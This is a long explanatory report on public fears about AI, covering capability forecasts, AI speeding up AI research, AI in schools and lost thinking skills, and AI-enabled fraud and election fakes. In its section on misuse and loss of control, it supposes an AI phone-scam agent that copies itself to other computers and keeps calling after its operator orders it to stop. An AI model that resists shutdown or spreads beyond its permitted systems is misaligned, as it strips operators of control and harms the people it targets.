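In the HSE and ROMIR survey, about half of respondents thought technology might outpace most people, but only about a quarter worried about it. The researchers didn't ask why, but the most likely reason is that the scenario doesn't describe any damage. A respondent told about bank fraud can picture an empty account, whereas falling behind technology is already normal for most people, who drive cars they can't repair and use a small fraction of what their phones can do.

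The scenario was also about "most people", but the respondents were relatively advanced IT users, many of whom probably expected to keep up. People who struggle with online banking might be much more concerned.

The Russian and American results are compatible under either explanation. An American who says AI is developing too fast may be thinking of takeover or unemployment, while the Russian question was only about mastering new technology.

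### How quickly abilities grow

METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, measures AI's ability by the length of the tasks it can do. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI agents. It then estimates how long a task can be before an agent's success rate falls to 50%, or to 80%. At the 80% level, a result of three hours means the agent succeeds at about four in five tasks that take a skilled person three hours, however long the agent itself takes.

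Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, found that the length of tasks AI models can complete with 50% reliability had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), forecasters lowered their estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, a difference that compounds over time.

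| Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times |
| 5.5 months | 4.5 times |
| 4.5 months | 6.3 times |
| 4 months | 8 times |

Task lengths are a shakier basis for predicting when AI will replace programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, point out that nobody knows what task length would be enough, or whether any would be. People also disagree about how much the doublings in task length will speed up, which can lead to vastly different forecasts.

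Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses a broader measure. Its Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale, so it can keep rising after models have nearly solved the older tests. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* (2025) reported that the best scores had risen almost twice as fast since spring 2024 as in the two years before. This is acceleration in the strict sense, though a one-point gain on the index doesn't correspond to any particular new skill.

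Both measures are weighted towards work that a computer or an expert can mark, so they give little evidence of whether AI is improving as quickly at calming an angry customer or running a small business.

### Who expected too little

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with about 18 months of actual progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

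| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| Task length of three hours at 80% success by the end of 2026 | most forecasters | reached in April 2026 |
| AI helps with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | most forecasters | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year between them by the end of 2026 | superforecasters | $100 billion a year by July |
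| AI solves an open mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems around 2054 | AI researchers (median) | September 2026 |
| No large effects on GDP or employment yet | most forecasters | none so far |

Forecasters made their largest errors about AI's abilities and their smallest about its economic effects. This makes sense if AI has improved faster than people have adopted it. It is therefore risky to assume that people who underestimated AI's mathematical ability are underestimating its effect on jobs by as much.

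Todd gives two reasons for his own mistakes. He expected progress to slow partway back to its pre-2024 trend, but it didn't. He also treated every point on a test as equally hard to gain. When a test is new, a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a score that looks negligible may need only a few doublings to become impressive.

Shorter-term forecasts were more accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were also close on several other tests, but they underestimated the result on Cybench, a test of hacking ability, by 20 points. So people can predict AI progress reasonably well a year ahead, at least sometimes. Todd's choice of forecasts may make forecasters' record look worse than a complete list would, but the estimate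 of 2054 was wrong whichever others he included.

TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* reports that 51% of Americans polled by YouGov said AI was evolving faster than they had expected.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

If AI helps researchers build better AI, the better AI can help them even more. A strong enough feedback loop would make the doublings come closer together. It would also leave people less time to notice and correct a dangerous system, which is why it matters so much to the argument that AI could take over.

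#### The evidence from Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the assessment.

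On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, progress was estimated at 1.9 times its earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. One possible reason for the gap is that the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that other developers tune their models more closely to the tests.

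METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. The speed-up due to AI alone would then be

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

METR said it wouldn't be surprised by an overall pace of 1.3 or 3 times the old one. With the same 80%, the AI speed-up would be between about 1.2 and 2.6 times.

Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was able to disclose the removal publicly, but it acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. The numbers behind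 the public statement and METR's conclusion are close, although the two sound very different.

#### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its October safety report on one of its models. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of model ability had risen steadily. Argon scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

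A month later, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told an interviewer that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He meant that AI was helping scientists design, train and debug the next models, not that it was redesigning itself without people, as the phrase often suggests.

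Both accounts can be true. An electric motor may keep a cyclist at a steady 20 km/h up a steepening hill. The motor is a major factor, but the cyclist doesn't accelerate. AI research may be similar if each advance is harder to find than the last. Releasing models more often doesn't prove that their abilities are growing faster either, since a company can split the same progress into smaller steps.

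The lab may also have sped up between October and late November. The written report still deserves more weight on acceleration than the interview, because it compared progress with an earlier trend. But both sources reflect the company's interests, since it has reasons to sound safe in a safety report and impressive in an interview.

#### The forecast for 2027

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, treated METR's assessment as their biggest reason for moving their forecasts earlier. The AI Futures Project's forecasters now all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

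A 1.7-fold speed-up in progress surprised them because it requires more than staff working 1.7 times as fast. Progress also depends on experiments, which need chips. If staff write code twice as fast but wait just as long for results, progress less than doubles. In August, their most aggressive model had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November below 4%.

They then used several methods to estimate when AI would replace the best researchers. Extrapolating from employees' reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. Extrapolating from a chart of how much of its research Anthropic had automated gave late 2027. Their main model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027.

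The agreement on a date within about 18 months is less impressive than it looks, because several of the methods use data from Anthropic. The forecasters also published quickly, warned of possible errors and couldn't firmly explain why their August model had been wrong. A model that has just made a large error may now be too sensitive to the result it failed to predict. Their forecast extrapolates from some real evidence of acceleration, but that evidence is much stronger for one company than for the whole industry.

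### Adoption, relearning and response

People took up generative AI faster than they took up the internet or the personal computer. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, found that about 39% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using it within two years of ChatGPT's release. To reach 20%, the internet took two years and the personal computer took three. But a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a month counts as a user, and use at work was still limited at the end of 2025, at 5.7% of work tasks in Todd's table.

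Adoption also varies within the same job. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT in which researchers used AI widely but got less help from it in the laboratory. AI can help a biologist draft a paper faster, for example, but the biologist still has to wait days for a cell culture to grow.

There is much less evidence about relearning. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports a survey of 5,154 US adults in which using AI seemed to raise people's confidence much faster than their knowledge. The participants came from an online panel and weren't randomly selected, and the survey can't prove that use caused either change. Still, if the pattern is real, asking people whether they are keeping up will miss many who aren't. But chatbots accept requests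 in ordinary language, so people may have less to learn than they did with earlier software.

Institutions are slower than AI developers, as the European Union's AI Act illustrates. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. If the length of tasks AI could complete doubled every seven months, it grew about fiftyfold during those 40 months. ChatGPT appeared halfway through, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models because the original proposal had none.

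Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that AI is advancing faster than many of the frameworks for testing, governing and adopting it. Even specialists have trouble keeping up, as shown by the title of Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, which refers to the International AI Safety Report. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), more than 1,350 employees of leading AI developers have called for an international effort to create the tools needed to manage the speed of development.

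A slow response isn't always bad, since a law written in a month may be obsolete or harmful a year later. Older laws also cover many new cases, such as fraud committed with a chatbot.

### Has speed itself done harm?

| Speed | What people have measured | What is extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Rapid growth on tests with clear answers, with signs of acceleration | AI replaces the best AI researchers in 2027 |
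| Adoption | Wide use, but for a small share of work at the end of 2025 | AI does much of the work in most firms |
| Relearning | Little beyond surveys of confidence and knowledge | Most people can't keep up |
| Response | Major laws take years | The gap between AI and the law keeps widening |

None of these measurements shows harm from speed itself. To show that, researchers would need to compare places or occupations where AI made the same changes at different speeds. Otherwise they can't tell whether any harm came from the speed of the change or from the change itself.

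Research on earlier technology suggests that the speed of change can matter. *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (Deming and Noray, 2020) used job advertisements from 2007 to 2019 to measure how quickly the skills in different occupations changed. Experience raised pay less in fast-changing occupations, presumably because some of what workers had learned was out of date. Graduates in subjects such as computer science started with high pay, but their advantage shrank quickly. This is a measurable cost of having to relearn, but it falls on people who were well paid to begin with, and the data predate today's chatbots.

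The decline in hiring of young Americans in occupations exposed to AI is the most plausible case so far of harm from AI's speed. A student who chose a four-year programming degree in autumn 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, would have graduated in 2026 into a much weaker market for beginners. If the same decline had taken twenty years, later students could have seen it coming and chosen something else. But it is still unclear how much of the decline AI caused, so harm from its speed remains speculation.

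## AI in place of teachers, and the loss of thinking skills

People who fear that AI will replace teachers worry that teachers will lose their jobs and that pupils will lose human contact. A separate fear, which has the most evidence behind it, is that pupils will let AI think for them and never learn to do it themselves. In several experiments, people who had used a chatbot did worse than others once they had to work without it, but in other experiments AI helped people learn.

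Each fear can come true without the others. A school could replace half its teachers with software that teaches children to reason well. Another could keep every teacher while its pupils use a chatbot to write their essays at home.

In the 2025 survey by HSE and ROMIR, Russians worried more about AI harming pupils' minds than about AI replacing teachers, and more of them thought such harm likely (45.7% versus 36.0%). The wording may have widened the gap. The first scenario described schools introducing AI too actively, which already sounds harmful. In the second, AI replaced teachers and the traditional education system disappeared, which people who disliked school might not mind.

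### What teachers do

| Task | Does AI do it now? |
|---|---|
| Explaining | Yes, at least for one willing learner at a time |
| Marking | Yes, for many kinds of work, but few teachers use it for this |
| Motivating | A little |
| Keeping order | No |
| Caring | It can write a kind reply, but it can't take responsibility for a child |
| Certifying | It can score an exam, but a school or exam board has to vouch for the result |

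Teachers mostly use AI outside lessons. Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026) questioned 545 US schoolteachers in April and May and found that 62% had used AI for their work. Among those users, 69% had made quizzes, study guides or other materials with it and 52% had planned lessons, but only 15%, or about 9% of all teachers surveyed (0.62 × 0.15), had used it for marking or written feedback. In a typical week, 74% of teachers didn't use AI during lessons.

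In the same survey, 57% of teachers said that AI makes it harder to judge how much their pupils know. Because of AI, 39% now require more work by hand, and 39% require more work in class.

### A school where software teaches

Pupils at Alpha School, a chain of private schools that began in Texas, learn academic subjects from software for about two hours a day. Adults called "guides" encourage and supervise them. In 2024 David Game College, a private school in London, started a similar course for about 20 teenagers, with three "learning coaches".

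At these schools, software has replaced teachers in explaining topics such as fractions, but adults still motivate, supervise and comfort the pupils. The London course also doesn't save much labour, since it has one adult for every seven pupils, which is more than most state schools can afford.

Suppose a state school with 300 pupils and 20 teachers adopts this model, and software takes over the explaining. The school would have the same number of posts if it employed 20 guides, but 12 fewer if it employed eight. Even with eight guides, pupils may not lose the human part of teaching, because a guide who no longer has to explain fractions may have more time to ask why a child is upset.

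The test scores of such schools are weak evidence about the software, because children whose parents choose and can afford an experimental private school would probably do well elsewhere too. A fair test would offer places by lottery and compare the winners with the losers.

### Are teachers losing their posts?

Most school systems have too few teachers. UNESCO estimated in 2024 that the world would need 44 million more teachers by 2030 to give every child a primary and secondary education. In 2025 the Learning Policy Institute, an American research organisation, counted about 411,500 US teaching posts that were vacant or held by someone without full certification, roughly one in eight. Education International (2026), a worldwide federation of teachers' unions, also lists persistent shortages among the profession's main problems.

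A teacher shortage protects teachers who already have jobs better than it protects the profession. A school that can't find a physics teacher may buy software for the class, find that parents tolerate it, and stop advertising the post, which eliminates a teaching job without dismissing anyone. Conversely, a school district that cuts teachers and buys AI in the same year may be cutting them because it has fewer pupils.

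Teachers are not very worried about being replaced by AI. In the Ipsos survey, 20% of them agreed that AI would eventually reduce the need for schoolteachers, while 68% disagreed, most of them strongly. Teachers have an interest in believing they will still be needed, but they also know better than anyone how much of their day they spend on things other than explaining.

### What teachers and parents worry about instead

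Teachers worry far more about their pupils. In the same survey, 65% said AI was hurting pupils' ability to form real-life relationships, and 59% said it was eroding trust between pupils and teachers. Asked how well the statement that AI makes it harder to learn critical thinking described their views, 54% said very or extremely well and 18% said somewhat well.

While 59% of teachers said AI was eroding trust between teachers and pupils, only 49% said that trust had got worse over the past ten years. Some teachers must either think AI is damaging trust that hasn't declined overall, or have simply agreed with a plausible statement.

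Educators and parents both worry about pupils using AI to cheat. Morning Consult's *AI Readiness in U.S. Schools* (2026), a survey of 1,019 US educators commissioned by the technology company IBM, found that their top concerns were pupils depending on AI and cheating with it. Child Trends' *Parents Want Schools to Teach Responsible AI* (2026) reports on a December 2025 survey of 720 US parents of 12- to 18-year-olds. More than a quarter put cheating and plagiarism first, ahead of harm to learning and weaker personal connections with teachers or classmates. The list of concerns did not include losing teachers. In the long run, 34.0% of the parents expected AI to help their child's education and 36.2% expected it to do harm.

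The wider public may also mind when teachers delegate work to AI. Education Week (2025) reports that in a June 2025 poll of 1,005 US adults, support had fallen especially for teachers using AI to prepare lesson plans. This is one of the most common uses of AI among teachers who use it.

#### Do parents want AI out of schools?

Polls by two campaigning organisations seem to disagree. The Institute for Family Studies' *Parents Support Pausing AI in Schools By 3-to-1* (2026) reports that 75% of 2,000 US parents surveyed by YouGov in July supported a pause on introducing AI into schools, while 25% opposed it. Terry's *Politically Divided Parents Find Common Ground in Concerns About AI in Schools* (2026) adds that 56% of parents in the institute's polling wanted schools to block pupils' use of AI completely. New York City has since banned AI up to eighth grade, when pupils are about 14, and Los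 Angeles has banned it in every grade.

By contrast, the National Parents Union's *Protect and Prepare, Not Ban and Abandon* (2026) calls the parents who want bans "a rounding error". Its evidence is that only 1% of parents want no screen time for learning and only 11% want screens banned for the youngest pupils. Both figures are about screens, so they don't show how many parents want to ban AI.

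The union also found that 85% of parents want schools to teach AI safety. If the parents in both polls had the same opinions, at least 41% (56 + 85 − 100) would want schools both to teach pupils about the dangers of AI and to stop them using it at school. These two wishes are consistent, and many parents want schools to treat drugs the same way.

Americans may be unusually wary of AI in schools. In a survey of 31 countries, Ipsos (2026) found far less support for banning AI in schools than for banning social media for children.

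### Can AI teach?

To find out whether AI helps people learn, researchers have to test them without it. Otherwise the test may only measure how well the AI answers the questions. In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random which students get the AI, so the keen ones are unlikely to end up mostly in one group.

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the trials described here, compared AI tutors with human tutors. It gave 2,383 people, mostly students aged 18 to 23, an hour with an AI tutor, an hour with a human tutor on a video call, or an hour of unrelated videos. Before and after the hour, everyone answered practice questions for the GRE, an American exam for postgraduate applicants. The 13 AI tutors ran on models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 Pro.

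After an hour with an AI tutor, students improved by about 6 percentage points more than those who watched videos, or one to two extra correct answers out of 27. Students with AI tutors and those with human tutors differed by only 0.6 points. The researchers could show that the two groups were equivalent in mathematics, but not in the verbal section, where students with human tutors had the highest average. One AI tutor cost less than 7 cents a session, compared with a market rate of about $75 for a human tutor.

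Those prices give poor schools good reason to try AI tutoring, but the study doesn't show that AI can run a class. The researchers excluded people who made little effort, answered too fast or kept switching to other browser tabs. That makes sense in a study of tutoring, but schoolteachers can't exclude such pupils and spend much of the day on them. The study also measured learning straight after the session. Handshake AI, the company that ran it, works in the AI industry.

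In other trials, AI assisted human tutors. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial on a mathematics platform in UK secondary schools, in which human tutors checked messages drafted by Google's LearnLM model before pupils saw them, and approved the vast majority unedited. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) reports that Tutor CoPilot, which suggests replies to human tutors, led them to ask more guiding questions and reveal fewer answers.

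| Trial | Learners | AI | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues | 2,383 young adults | 13 models of 2026 | human tutors | no meaningful difference overall |
| UK mathematics trial | 165 pupils | LearnLM, checked by human tutors | human tutors alone | 5.5 points more likely to solve a problem on the next topic |
| Tutor CoPilot | 1,800 US pupils with 900 tutors | GPT-4, advising human tutors | human tutors alone | 4 points more likely to master a topic |

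The UK researchers call their trial exploratory. The same tutors worked with and without LearnLM, so they may have carried its ideas into their other sessions, which would make the AI look less useful than it was.

A specially designed AI tutor can teach better than a class, at least for a short time. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) describes a trial by Kestin and colleagues in a university physics course, where students learned more from such a tutor than from active-learning classes. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* tested a simpler kind of help, written hints for mathematics problems, on 274 people. Those who got ChatGPT's hints gained 17%, compared with about 2% for those who got no hints, and gains from ChatGPT's hints did not differ significantly from gains from human-written ones.

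#### An ordinary chatbot

Most students use an ordinary chatbot rather than a special tutor. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 US undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Only some could use AI, mainly GPT-4o. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the AI group scored 7.2 points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later it was still 3.9 points ahead, though that difference could be due to chance. A few students broke the rules during the first test, which may account for about a fifth of the initial gain.

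Students who had AI write for them submitted much better essays, but a week later, writing without AI, they had no advantage. This fits the fear about thinking skills, but the group was very small. If about half the students (105) could use AI, 70% of those did, and 9% of the users only delegated, the group had about seven members (105 × 0.7 × 0.09). They also chose to delegate, so they may have been less interested to begin with.

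Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other experiments and found an average gain in test scores of 0.19 standard deviations. That gain would move a student from the middle of a group of 100 past about seven or eight others.

### The Turkish mathematics experiment

The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), a study of nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, about fifty classes practised mathematics in one of three ways over four 90-minute sessions. One group had only textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The third used GPT Tutor, which included advice from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. Both programs ran on GPT-4.

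During practice, GPT Base raised pupils' scores by 48% and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. Bastani and colleagues found that in a later exam taken without help, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than pupils who had never had access to AI, whereas GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm.

These are relative changes. If the textbook group had averaged 40 marks out of 100 both times, the results would have looked roughly like this:

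| Group | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 40 | 40 |
| GPT Base | 59 | 33 |
| GPT Tutor | 91 | about 40 |

GPT Tutor prevented the harm, but it didn't make pupils better at mathematics than textbooks did, as *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* also points out. A parent who saw only the practice scores would still think both programs were excellent.

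Bastani and colleagues think that pupils used GPT Base as a "crutch". The most likely mechanism is that a pupil who asks for the answer finishes the exercise without doing the thinking it was meant to teach.

#### Later studies

None of the later studies repeats the Turkish experiment exactly, but several find the same gap between assisted work and unassisted results. In *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026), university students learning mathematical proof did better on homework when they had an AI tutor, but no better on exams. Strömberg and colleagues (2026), whose study Contractor and Reyes summarise, found that AI lowered Chinese secondary pupils' exam scores, mainly among those who finished their homework fastest. Pupils who used AI but spent as long on homework as their classmates scored just as well.

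*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that pupils on a commercial mathematics platform studied less and learned less after ChatGPT appeared. It covers millions of interactions over almost three years, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of one school. But it relied on natural differences in how easily pupils could hand a problem to AI, not on an experiment.

A simple correlation between AI use and low marks is much weaker evidence. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning* (2026) found that students who used a chatbot more tended to score lower on their next exam. But less confident students also used it more, even among those with the same previous mark, so they may have used it because they were struggling.

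Experiments that steer people towards better habits avoid this problem. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments, which gave all learners the same AI tool but encouraged some to think for themselves, for example by withholding answers or making them take notes. In four, the learners who were encouraged to do so did better on later tests. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) also supports the idea that design matters.

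A better model might not improve learning by itself, because it is better at doing students' homework as well as at explaining. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools earlier studies, found no significant difference in effect between versions of ChatGPT.

### Adults who rely on AI

Adults can develop the same habit. In three experiments by Liu and colleagues (2026), AI improved people's performance in mathematics and reading, but when they later worked without it, they gave up sooner and did worse. Those who had asked it for hints later did better on their own than those who had asked for answers.

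Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied software developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI scored 50% on a test taken without AI, compared with 67% for those who hadn't used it. The research came from Anthropic, which sells AI to programmers and so had a commercial interest in the opposite result.

Other adults have learned from AI. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which senior patent lawyers did better work on their own after using an AI drafting assistant, while junior lawyers did not. The seniors may have known enough to notice what was good about the assistant's drafts.

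All these studies measure what people failed to learn or how hard they tried, but a study of doctors comes closer to measuring a skill that people already had. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies in Poland, where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found such growths fell from 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. The result is worrying because the doctors were experienced. But patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall.

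### A lower score is not always a lasting loss

Someone who does worse without AI may have lost a skill, be out of practice, or never have learned it. The Turkish pupils were new to the material, so they probably failed to learn some of it, and a teacher could teach it again.

To find out whether a loss lasts, researchers need at least one more test, after people have worked without AI for a while. In this invented example, everyone starts with a score of 60:

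| Person | Before using AI | Just after losing AI | After three months without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of practice | 60 | 52 | 60 |
| Lasting loss | 60 | 52 | 52 |

A study that ends with the second test can't distinguish between these people. Even Contractor and Reyes, who tested students again after a week, measured only how much they remembered about one topic. A week is also too short to show what happens to a child who uses AI for ten years of school.

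Some losses may not matter much either. Most adults are worse at long division than their grandparents were, and few miss the skill. Losing the ability to judge an argument would be far more serious, because people need it to notice when AI is wrong. This ability is what people usually mean by thinking for oneself, but none of the tests above measures it directly.

### How well supported is each fear?

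The fear that AI will take teachers' jobs is mostly speculation. Good evidence shows that AI can explain things to willing learners, and schools short of money or staff have reasons to use it. But the trials don't test whether software can keep thirty reluctant children working, and adults still do that job in the schools that have tried replacing lessons with software.

*Teaching loses its human part.* The evidence for this fear is weak. Many teachers say that AI is harming trust and relationships, but these are impressions, and most don't use AI in lessons. AI could even leave more time for pupils, since 22% of the teachers who use it say it saves them at least three hours a week, but the survey didn't cover what they do with those hours.

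Some people fear that AI will make people stop thinking for themselves. There is evidence for a narrower claim, that people who let AI do an exercise often learn less from it. The claim that this will add up over years of schooling is extrapolation, and the claim that a generation will permanently lose the ability to reason is speculation. The studies of hints and note-taking suggest that schools can do something about the habit of letting AI do the exercises, which is what would cause such a loss.

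## Scams, false information and surveillance

Some fears about AI concern people who use it to harm others deliberately, such as a scammer who uses a chatbot to write to pensioners. These fears rank high in surveys, and much of what people fear is already happening. Criminals use AI to imitate voices, propagandists use it to invent journalists, and police and employers use it to watch people. There is much less evidence that AI fakes have changed an election, and no country yet gives every citizen a single score for good behaviour.

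### Misuse, accident and loss of control

*Misuse* is harm that people do on purpose with the help of AI. Harm that nobody intended is an accident. In January 2020, for example, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he hadn't committed, because facial recognition software had wrongly matched his photo to a shoplifter's. The police were careless, but they were trying to catch a thief. Loss of control means that the operators can't promptly stop or correct the AI.

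Some cases fit two of these definitions. Suppose a criminal starts an AI agent that phones pensioners, pretends to be their bank and asks for their passwords. The criminal later orders the agent to stop, but it has copied itself to other computers and keeps calling.

In the first week, the case is only one of misuse. After the order to stop, it is also a loss of control, which can happen to dishonest operators as well as honest ones. It is still misuse because the operator started it.

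| | Operators can stop the AI | Operators can't stop the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Someone intended the harm | misuse | misuse and loss of control |
| Nobody intended the harm | accident | loss of control |

The distinction matters because arresting the criminal would end ordinary misuse but not these calls. Something similar happened in 1988, when Robert Tappan Morris, a student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer much faster than he had planned. A friend sent out instructions for stopping it, but the program had slowed the network so much that many people got them too late. Quinnipiac's question about whether people or autonomous agents are the greater concern has no answer for such a case.

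### How much fraud involves AI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about a million complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. According to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), 22,364 of the complaints (2.2%) included information related to AI, with losses of $893 million (4.3% of the total).

| Type of fraud | All losses ($ million) | AI-related losses ($ million) | AI-related share |
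|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | 8,649 | 632 | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (criminals pose as a boss or supplier) | 3,047 | 30 | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | 2,135 | 19 | 0.9% |
| Romance and other confidence scams | 929 | 19 | 2.0% |
| All complaints | 20,877 | 893 | 4.3% |

The scams that probably frighten families most are those in which criminals imitate a loved one in trouble. The FBI puts losses from these "distress" scams at just over $5 million, or about 0.6% of AI-related losses. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) reports one such case and a voice expert's advice that every family should agree on a safe word.

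The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Investment scams, which cause unusually large losses, made up 19% of AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints, so the difference is not evidence that AI makes scams twice as damaging. Outside investment scams, the averages were much closer, at about $14,500 for AI-related complaints and $13,100 for all complaints.

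The total could be too low, because victims may never find out that their investment adviser was a chatbot. It could also be too high, if it includes complaints about fake "AI trading robots" from swindlers who used no AI. Losses from all investment scams are much larger than the AI-related part, and the FBI argues from this that many victims don't notice AI. But criminals ran investment scams long before chatbots, and many may still do without them, so the gap doesn't show that victims are missing AI. The figures also don't show a trend, because the FBI had no AI-related category in earlier years.

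#### The chief executive on the phone

In November 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with using AI to defraud companies of more than $129 million between July 2024 and February 2026. According to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026), the indictment describes the scheme in four steps:

1. Someone told an employee that the company needed help with a confidential deal.
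2. On a call, AI imitated the chief executive's voice or image and told the employee to contact lawyers at a large international firm.
3. The conspirators then posed as those lawyers, which made the deal look genuine.
4. The employee wired the money to an account that the group controlled.

The alleged victims include a Missouri hospital system, which lost $4.8 million, and a British financial technology company, which lost $11.6 million. The three defendants were awaiting extradition from Europe, and no court has yet tried the charges.

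If the allegations are true, the FBI's count probably misses a lot of corporate fraud. Spread evenly over 20 months, $129 million comes to about $77 million in 2025, more than twice the AI-related losses that all businesses reported under business email compromise that year. Some of the victims were outside the US, but others may not have known or reported that the voice was artificial.

### False information

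People who fear AI-made false information may be claiming that fakes exist, that people believe them, or that believing them changes how people vote or whom they trust.

The first claim is true. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in news outlets around the world. OpenAI detected and stopped it. Deck (2026) reports in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that US campaigns spent more than 3,000 times as much promoting such ads as in the 2024 cycle, when they spent about $60,000. The increase is so large partly because the 2024 figure was so small, and an ad made with AI can be truthful.

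Some evidence suggests that people believe the fakes. Legitimate outlets published copy from the Iranian operation, so it fooled at least some editors. Chatbots may not be much help in checking a picture. In tests by the Brennan Center, a US policy institute where Ahmed works, chatbots consistently disputed election conspiracy theories, but most couldn't identify AI-made images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves.

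The third claim has the least support. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that James Talarico, one of the candidates opponents faked most often, won the Senate race in Texas. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the AI-made ads, and their party did badly. But Talarico might have won by more without the fakes, and the Republicans might have done even worse without the ads. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) also treats the technology's effectiveness as an open question.

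Fakes could also damage trust in genuine evidence, because a politician caught on camera can now blame AI. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested this kind of excuse on American adults. Dismissing a true scandal as misinformation helped politicians keep support among people who had read about it, but not among those who had seen it on video. People still trusted video enough at the time for the excuse to fail, but video fakes have improved a great deal since.

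### Can AI change people's minds?

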